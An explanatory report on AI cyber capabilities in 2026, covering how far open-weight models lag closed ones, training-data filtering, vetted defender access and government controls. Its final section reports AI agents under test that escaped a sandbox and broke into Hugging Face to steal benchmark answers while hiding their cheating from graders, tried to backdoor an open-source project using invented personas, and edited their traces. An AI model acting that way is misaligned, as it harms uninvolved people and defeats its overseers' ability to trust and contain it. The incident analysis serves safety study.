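On 23 July, days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights of its model Kimi K3, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, released their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It found K3 better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the strongest US models, which the testers ran with safeguards off. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the US models' average score on the exploit-writing test.

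| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench flaws used to run any code, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 also completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, in April, so K3 was about three months behind by that measure. On ExploitBench, K3 never reached the top level, which Mythos Preview had reached on half of the flaws, so the time lag on that benchmark was still growing and its eventual length was unknown.

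The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 scored close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular general benchmarks, which would have suggested hardly any lag. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests why K3 could still be far behind in offensive cyber capabilities. A US official had accused Moonshot of *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If Moonshot did train K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming, K3 may have seen little about attacks. This explanation is a guess based on an allegation.

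The lag also depends on which company released a model last. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and CAISI soon rated it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On that test, an open-weight model had almost caught up with Mythos Preview in about four months.

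### Kimi K3.1 Pro catches up with Mythos 5

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October, and its weights followed in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic had released to selected partners in June. AISI used three new ranges with stronger security than its earlier ones. According to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*, the new ranges include basic defences such as real-time antivirus software, but no human defenders or penalty for setting off alerts.

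*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network called Doing Life in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close. Neither took over Zero Energy, which both of OpenAI's Astra models had solved. There are too few successes to show which of the two models is better, but the results support AISI's description of them as comparable.

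*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test but used K3.1 Pro as released, and that K3.1 Pro refused nothing. The test therefore shows what anyone can get from K3.1 Pro, whereas even Anthropic's approved partners might not get the help from Mythos 5 that AISI did. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

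K3.1 Pro lagged Mythos 5 by four or five months, depending on whether one counts to its release or to the publication of its weights. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same while the capabilities available to everyone have increased.

### Time to prepare

Because open-weight models lag behind the strongest closed ones, defenders who can use the closed models have some time to find and fix flaws before attackers have a similarly capable model without safeguards. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so if the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. Martin reports that the NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

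Four months is short compared with the time repairs take. Carlini and colleagues give maintainers up to 135 days (about four and a half months), and many organisations then take months to install the patch. Even if a defender found a flaw on the day a new closed model came out, many users could still be exposed when the open-weight equivalent appeared.

A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the closed models are. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open ones can. After a sudden jump like the one in April, the difference would be larger. Defenders should therefore plan for the ability they expect attackers to get next, and treat the date attackers will get it as a rough guess.

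### Leaving attack material out of training

Retraining can easily remove a model's refusals because the model still has the ability to do the harmful task. A safeguard that works after the weights are published would have to keep the model from gaining that ability. The main candidate is to leave material about attacks out of the training data.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting flaws as its training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from the results. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

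The company then compared the model with a version trained without these cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to exploit the flaw and run code of its choice. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. K3, the previous model, had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

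Filtering therefore removed 9.5 of the 57 percentage points by which the unfiltered model beat K3, or about a sixth. The rest remained, probably because exploiting a flaw takes the same understanding of code as fixing one. If the three attempts were independent, the effect per attempt was a little larger, with the chance of success falling from about 54% to 43%. That would not hinder an attacker much, because trying again takes little effort.

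Moonshot also started filtering late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so the filtering could not remove what K3 had already learned about security. The result is good evidence about late filtering, but it doesn't show what a developer could achieve by filtering from the beginning.

Researchers have tested early filtering mostly in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text on dual-use biology from the *pretraining* data, the text from which a language model first learns. The resulting models did poorly on questions related to biological weapons but kept their general abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through *fine-tuning*, further training on selected material, even after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens.

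That is encouraging, but a well-funded group could train on far more data than the attempts to restore the biology knowledge did. Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 80,000 times as many as those attempts used.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites newer work in which filtering took orders of magnitude more fine-tuning compute to undo than other protections did. One of the studies it cites, by Rathi and Radford, found that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. The largest model in that study had 1.8 billion parameters, while Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion, so the finding is a weak basis for predicting how filtering would work in models like K3.

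Cyber skills will probably be harder to remove by filtering training data than knowledge of biology. A model that has never read about a particular virus lacks facts it can't easily work out, but one that has never read about exploits can still study a program's source code, run it and learn from the errors. Removing that skill might mean filtering out so much material about programming that few people would want the model.

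### The argument over release

Fasano and colleagues make Anthropic's case for caution. They argue that the limited release of Mythos Preview let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar model. They say GLM-5.3 now gives attackers such a model with weak safeguards, but accept that it can also help defenders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours a cautious approach to open models in general.

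Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more models with public weights. According to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for openness is that it keeps power from becoming too concentrated. Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips that run both open and closed models, so each has a commercial reason for its position. Seger's argument would hold even if open models increased the number of attacks, because it concerns a different harm.

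On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He argued that this weakened the case for a ban, as Blanco reports. His point is a fair challenge to predictions of a sudden disaster, but it is weaker evidence against a steady increase in ordinary attacks. Investigators can seldom trace an attack to a private copy of a model, and by November the NCSC was seeing attackers use cheap open-weight models, though against familiar weaknesses.

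Moonshot takes a position between the two. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company does not want its open models to be better at hacking than every existing model. Moonshot argues that abilities should spread gradually, and said in October that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's tests don't settle whether that was true. K3.1 Pro failed on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra did not, but Astra had been public for less than two months when Moonshot made the claim.

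The filtering may have mattered more for K3.1 Pro's rank among open models than for its absolute ability. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, so K3.1 Pro would have been the stronger of the two without filtering, but the released version was not. Moonshot's rule sets no fixed upper limit, because each new closed model raises the level at which the company considers an open release acceptable, whether or not defenders have caught up.

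Restrictions in one country would also have limited effect while the leading open models come from another. In October, China proposed its own export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities. Baptista reports that the draft was still open for comment, and it is unclear whether the rules would cover a general coding model like K3.1 Pro.

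Testing before publication is a more modest step that both sides could accept. Reflection had Irregular evaluate Beam's cyber abilities before release. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro as a hosted service less than two weeks before its deadline for publishing the weights, and AISI's results came out about a month after that deadline. Outside tests can influence the decision to publish only if the developer waits for the results before setting a date.

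## Giving defenders access first

AI developers give defenders their strongest models first so that defenders can fix flaws in the months before attackers get a comparable open-weight model. Attackers can't later exploit the fixed flaws on updated machines. Anthropic started Project Glasswing for this purpose in April 2026. OpenAI and Google have since given some models first to vetted defenders, whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

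### From discovery to installation

Discovering a software flaw protects users only once they have installed a patch for it. After a model discovers a possible flaw, someone has to validate it by checking whether it is real and how serious it is. The finder then discloses it to the maintainers, who write a patch for users to install.

Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws a month in a group of programs (all figures here are invented). Reviewers can validate 300, the finders can report 250, and maintainers can patch 60. By the time attackers get a similar model, each patch has reached half of the machines that run these programs.

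| Step (invented figures) | Starting point | Ten times the discovery | Twice the patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found per month | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Capacity to validate | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Capacity to disclose | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Capacity to patch | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Share of machines updated | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Benefit, in flaws removed from every machine** | **30** | **30** | **60** |

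The benefit per month is

$$R=u\times\min(d,v,r,p)$$

where $d$, $v$, $r$ and $p$ are the monthly capacities for discovery, validation, reporting and patching, and $u$ is the share of machines that users update. Finding ten times as many flaws changes nothing here, because maintainers can still patch only 60 a month. Doubling the patching doubles the benefit, and so would getting every user to install the patches.

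The calculation treats all flaws as equally dangerous. If maintainers fix the worst ones first, 60 patches could remove much more than a proportional share of the risk, so careful validation is worth some delay. Finding more flaws can also do harm, because unchecked reports take up maintainers' time and a list of thousands of unpatched flaws would be very useful to anyone who stole it.

### Project Glasswing

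Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Many other organisations run the partners' code, so a single fix can protect many of those outside the project. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that the project, called Glasswing, later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

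In the first month or so, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of which were of high or critical severity. The partners may not have fixed all the flaws they found.

Anthropic's separate search of open-source software is easier to follow, because the company publishes a running count. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for all its models:

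| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic describes human review of the findings as the step that limits how fast it can disclose them. The outside firms had reviewed only about one finding in six. They confirmed 94% of those, so false alarms are not the main problem. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. Many confirmed flaws were still unreported.

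Maintainers are the next bottleneck. A post on the mailing list of Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, records that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. Over roughly the next five months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. The patched share of reported flaws doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of those reports were recent, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so the true backlog is probably a little smaller.

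Several maintainers asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. Companies that scanned their own code with its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they did not have to wait for a volunteer to read an outsider's report.

Outsiders have criticized the project. Five months in, the security company VulnCheck counted only 202 fixes, or 0.8% of the findings. If VulnCheck and Anthropic define a fix the same way, fixes have come much faster since then. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic has partly answered him by publishing details as disclosure periods end, but most of the findings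 are still secret.

By November, maintainers had patched under 2% of the possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found in open-source code. Several hundred fixes in widely used software are still useful, particularly if they address the worst flaws. But Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro that same month, so attackers can now search for the unpatched flaws with a model about as capable as Mythos 5.

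### How Mozilla kept up

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, patched far faster than most open-source projects. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws the model found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

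Mozilla was prepared for Mythos Preview because it had already built a system around an earlier model. The system reproduced each bug, removed duplicates and passed the result to the right engineers, so the team only had to swap in the new model. If a crash looks like the kind an attacker could use, the team also assumes it is exploitable and fixes it without spending time on proof.

An attacker would usually need to combine several of the 180 bugs rated high to take over a computer through Firefox, so that total is not a count of attacks prevented. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, which is more help than most open-source projects could get.

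### Who gets access, and on what checks

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing members itself. In October, it moved them into an expanded Cyber Verification Program, to which other defenders can apply. Anthropic divides the programme into three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Main checks | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Proof of identity or business registration, secure login | None by default |
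| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Also background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of past testing work | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids | Organisations | Also a detailed review in collaboration with the US government | 25 |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed the longer reviews. Some uses, such as extortion and mass data destruction, remain forbidden in every tier.

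OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Daybreak Aims to Find, Fix, and Verify Software Vulnerabilities Faster* describes its spring version, in which verified defenders could use GPT-5.5 for defensive work and a smaller group could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attack tests. Since August, OpenAI has offered two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue suits most defenders and removes the outer safeguards from general models. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and requires legal assurances that the work is authorised. Since September, it has also required individual users to log in with a physical security key, which makes their accounts harder to steal.

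In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find vulnerabilities, to a small group of Daybreak Red customers. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that by default these customers can use its API only from approved networks. Google had also released Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first, in September.

OpenAI has itself used these models to look for flaws. GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 vulnerabilities in the kernel of a popular operating system, all of which could give an ordinary user higher privileges. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high-severity, and Mozilla has already fixed many of them. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), OpenAI also sent Linux developers 304 critical findings, with a proposed fix for each. A proposed fix saves maintainers some time, but they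 still have to check that it works and breaks nothing else.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes another attempt to relieve maintainers. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits, OpenAI's partner, review the models' findings before maintainers see them and help write the patches. This addresses the right bottleneck, but it depends on skilled people, who are scarce.

Identity checks can't rule out a dishonest employee, and an honest customer's agent may still attack something it shouldn't. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber on hard tasks surrounded by easy targets that were off limits. Without special safety instructions, the model attacked an off-limits target in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. At that lower rate, a security team that starts thousands of runs could still see a few such attacks.

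### Removing whole classes of flaw

Patching flaws one at a time is slow, no matter how good the models are at finding them. The alternative is to design software so that a whole class of flaw cannot occur or is useless to attackers.

Security researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with shared templates used by its privileged code. Mozilla fixed each case and also made the templates unchangeable by default, which spared it an unknown number of further patches. When it later read the records of its AI searches, it saw that the models had tried this kind of escape many times and that the new design had stopped them.

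In *formal verification*, engineers state a property that a program should have and write a computer-checked mathematical proof that the program always has it. The proof covers every input within its stated scope, whereas ordinary testing tries only some inputs. This work has been too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

AI models could lower that cost by writing the proofs, since the computer check would catch any step that doesn't follow. Developers could then verify software that nobody would have paid experts to verify by hand.

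The guarantees are narrow, however. A proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error, but only while it runs one task at a time and only for inputs up to a set size. The proof does not cover a real program that runs several tasks at once or accepts a larger file. A program free of memory errors can still show one customer another customer's records, because preventing that requires a separate proof.

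Verification also does not protect old copies that nobody updates. It is most useful for new code and for libraries that many programs share. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund of usage credits to help open-source maintainers, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* lists resistance to whole classes of attack among the fund's three aims.

### When a government cuts off access

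The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that a government can end a defender's access overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski report that legal commentators considered it the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model. The US Commerce Department had required a licence for foreign users, but it published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Some businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task.

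On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the directive four days later, and in return Anthropic accepted conditions on detecting security risks, working on shared standards and reporting malicious activity. Riegler and colleagues report that government researchers had tested the safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong".

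The US government had a reason to act quickly, since researchers had just bypassed the safeguards on a powerful model. But its order also cut off foreign defenders, and attackers could turn to open-weight models that no licence covers. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation, where the United States kept the power to deny GPS to others in a crisis and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. If Washington suspends models often, allies will have the same incentive to look elsewhere, including to Chinese models.

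American officials may already intervene in AI model releases more often than the public knows. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects US government systems, examines unreleased models and occasionally slows their release. The administration has reportedly rejected or pulled back several models. Secrecy may protect sensitive findings, but defenders can't plan around decisions they don't know about.

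### Findings that stay secret

Governments may also want to limit the research itself. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told US officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three paused. Barrett (2026) wrote on 8 December, in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, that the NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause.

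In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect NIST's *post-quantum* standards, newer schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. The statement did not announce a pause, but the companies have restricted access to the findings. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods.

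Secrecy makes more sense for a weakness in the mathematics of a common cryptographic scheme than for an ordinary bug. One set of maintainers can patch a bug in a program within weeks, but a weakness in the scheme affects everyone who uses it, and they all have to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, even after bringing the work forward by years, and a hospital or a small bank may well take longer.

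Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The joint statement partly supports this argument, since two companies made their discoveries separately, though not necessarily the same ones. A pause would reduce the risk of theft, but if others are close behind, it would mostly deprive defenders of warning.

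The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. The companies have at least told everyone which encryption to move to, which is the part most organisations can act on. But an organisation that can't replace everything at once would also want to know which scheme to replace first, and only the people with access to the findings can tell it.

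### Does AI favour attack or defence?

The best case for defence is that each program contains a limited number of flaws. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla had seen no bug among the 271 that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. A shortage of such researchers had protected attackers, and AI relieves it.

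Defenders also have some lasting advantages. They have the source code, they can check a change before releasing it, and a fix protects every user who installs it. Mozilla plans to scan new code automatically as its developers submit it. If that becomes normal, an attacker would have to find a flaw that an equally good model had already missed. Defenders had an early success in July 2025, when Google's Big Sleep agent identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a very common database engine. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and the maintainers patched it before anyone exploited it.

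The strongest argument that attackers have the advantage is that defenders need time to repair software and install the fixes. Defenders have to confirm a flaw, get a maintainer to fix it, and schedule a time to restart the servers, all steps that an attacker can skip. Better models help both sides find flaws faster, but the defenders' slow steps involve people. Many devices also run software that nobody maintains, so a flaw in them is permanent.

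Developers also keep writing new code, some of it with AI and without much understanding of what it does, so the supply of flaws may never run out. It may not be running out in Firefox either, since GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 serious flaws months after Mozilla fixed the 271. The newer model may have been finding what remained of a shrinking supply, or deeper flaws that the older one couldn't detect. The counts don't show which, because the two searches used different models and probably different amounts of effort.

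Woodward and Rogoyski draw on work by the researcher Rebecca Slayton, who argues that the balance between attack and defence depends on what it costs each organisation to build and manage its abilities. This fits the evidence better than the idea that one side will win everywhere. A well-staffed project such as Firefox will probably become harder to attack. An organisation with old systems and no security team will face better attackers with much the same defences, possibly for many years. Attackers are likely to gain more overall in the next year or two, because the number of known flaws is growing much faster than the number of patches.

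### Who is left out

Vetted access could widen this gap. Glasswing's outside launch partners were all American, and most were very large companies. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. These requirements are reasonable for someone who wants help writing exploits, but they favour established firms.

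Smaller organisations can still benefit indirectly. Most run software made by others, so a fix in Windows or Linux helps them if they install it. Anthropic lets individuals, including volunteer maintainers, apply for its lowest tier. It also lets approved security firms use the models for customers, as long as the customers receive only finished work and never prompt the model themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a similar arrangement with security companies. A small hospital could get help this way if it can pay for it.

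Countries have fewer ways to avoid this problem. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access together with the US government, so a foreign operator that wants to test its own power grid at that level depends partly on US approval. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, share computing power with their neighbours and keep open-weight models as a fallback. The fallback is limited because attackers can download the same model on the same day. They also recommend continued spending on basic security, which requires no one's permission and would have stopped most intrusions seen so far.

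## AI agents that attacked real systems during tests

Refusals, identity checks and vetted access are mainly meant to stop people from misusing a model. In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and people without being asked to, while their developers and a government institute were testing how well the agents could hack.

### Why testers switch the safeguards off

A capability test should measure the most a model could do for an attacker who had stolen it or got around its safeguards. A model that refuses to write exploits would score close to zero on an exploit benchmark, however skilled it was. OpenAI therefore ran its cyber tests without the classifiers that protect its public models, and AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers too. AISI also gave its agents open internet access, since a human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes these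 choices as common practice.

This tradeoff was reasonable with older models, because an agent that lost track of its task after a few commands posed little threat to anyone outside the test. AISI acknowledges that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. By July 2026, testers were letting some of the strongest models work on hacking tasks for many hours with reduced safeguards.

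### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. Agents reached the internet on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and broke into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July. The research model was responsible for most of the intrusion.

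According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

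The known harm was smaller than one would expect from those numbers. According to Hugging Face's findings, relayed in Axios' *Scoop*, the only customer assets the agents accessed there were solutions to ExploitGym and the related CyberGym benchmark. But the agents also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's systems and entered four accounts on other services. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never went into use. An intruder with the same access and worse intentions could have done far more harm.

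Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, while following up an alert about its own systems. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to intervene. In May, agents in training runs had begun leaving each other messages in a shared internal service, and an OpenAI team saw one agent using the messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the internal service. They repaired it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July, the day before agents reached the internet again. OpenAI says the leaders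 responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the messages.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's incident began less than two weeks later. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, so the incident did not involve an escape. It was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

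Most of the actions were part of one effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent strangers messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours.

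The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who received a suspicious file opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped every run within about an hour.

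Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software in the public repository that most Python programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the four incidents, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company came across the missing records in August.

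### Chasing the score

The Hugging Face agents seem to have been trying to cheat. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a good score without doing the task as its designers intended. The agents were supposed to write exploits but went looking for the answers instead. They kept looking after they left the sandbox, when they could have done many other things.

OpenAI's examination of the model's training supports this explanation. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program gained access to the original and copied it, and the automatic grader rewarded the copy. Such cheating became more common during the training runs that produced the research model. The models also sometimes tampered with their outputs or message logs to hide the cheating from automated graders. An agent aiming only to finish the task would have had no reason to hide it.

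The behaviour was worse on harder tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 are 22% of the benchmark but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also used the board more when OpenAI let them reason for longer. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability tests.

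Score-seeking explains the AISI incident less well. The agents were trying to solve the range by attacking people who had nothing to do with it, as a real criminal might, rather than looking for an answer key. In both incidents, though, agents kept trying after the intended route failed.

### Instructions without limits

AISI never told its agents to leave outside systems alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task could not be solved within its limits. An agent given a goal, internet access and no rules might treat every system it can reach as a permitted target.

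Anthropic's experiments provide some support for this. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and treated the company as part of the exercise. When researchers reran parts of that record with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI similarly found in preliminary tests that using the instructions and scaffold from its public products cut its models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Because the scaffold changed too, the instructions may not account for the whole reduction.

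Missing limits do not fully explain the agents' behavior. Some of AISI's agents overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. A human security tester would not expect to need a rule against deceiving strangers, and AISI had assumed that a model with alignment training (training to act as its developers intend) would not need one either.

### Weak isolation

Better isolation would have prevented most of the harm. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. AISI's agents could not have contacted anyone without the access AISI gave them. OpenAI's sandbox had no direct internet connection, but it relied on shared services that could provide an indirect one.

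Weak isolation can let an agent reach real systems, but it doesn't explain why the agent attacks them. In most of AISI's 122 runs, the agent had the same open connection but stayed within the task. OpenAI's agents had to break through their isolation, so its weakness can't have been what started their attacks. Weak isolation is still the cause that testers can fix most reliably, because they don't need to understand the model first. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

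### An honest mistake or a lasting disposition?

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its working notes that it was in a simulation. If it believed this, its attacks were closer to mistakes than to misconduct. In July, Anthropic took roughly that view of its own incidents, but it later said it had relied too much on the model's stated beliefs.

Several experiments changed Anthropic's mind. Its researchers edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and restarted the model from chosen points in the record. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown individual pieces of evidence without the rest of the record, were much more likely to recognise a real system than the copy that had been pursuing the task. Measurements of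 the model's internal activity weakly supported these findings.

Anthropic calls the two problems biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They rebuilt the original test as a simulation and found that the model often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A sincere belief that everyone was simulated can't explain those cases.

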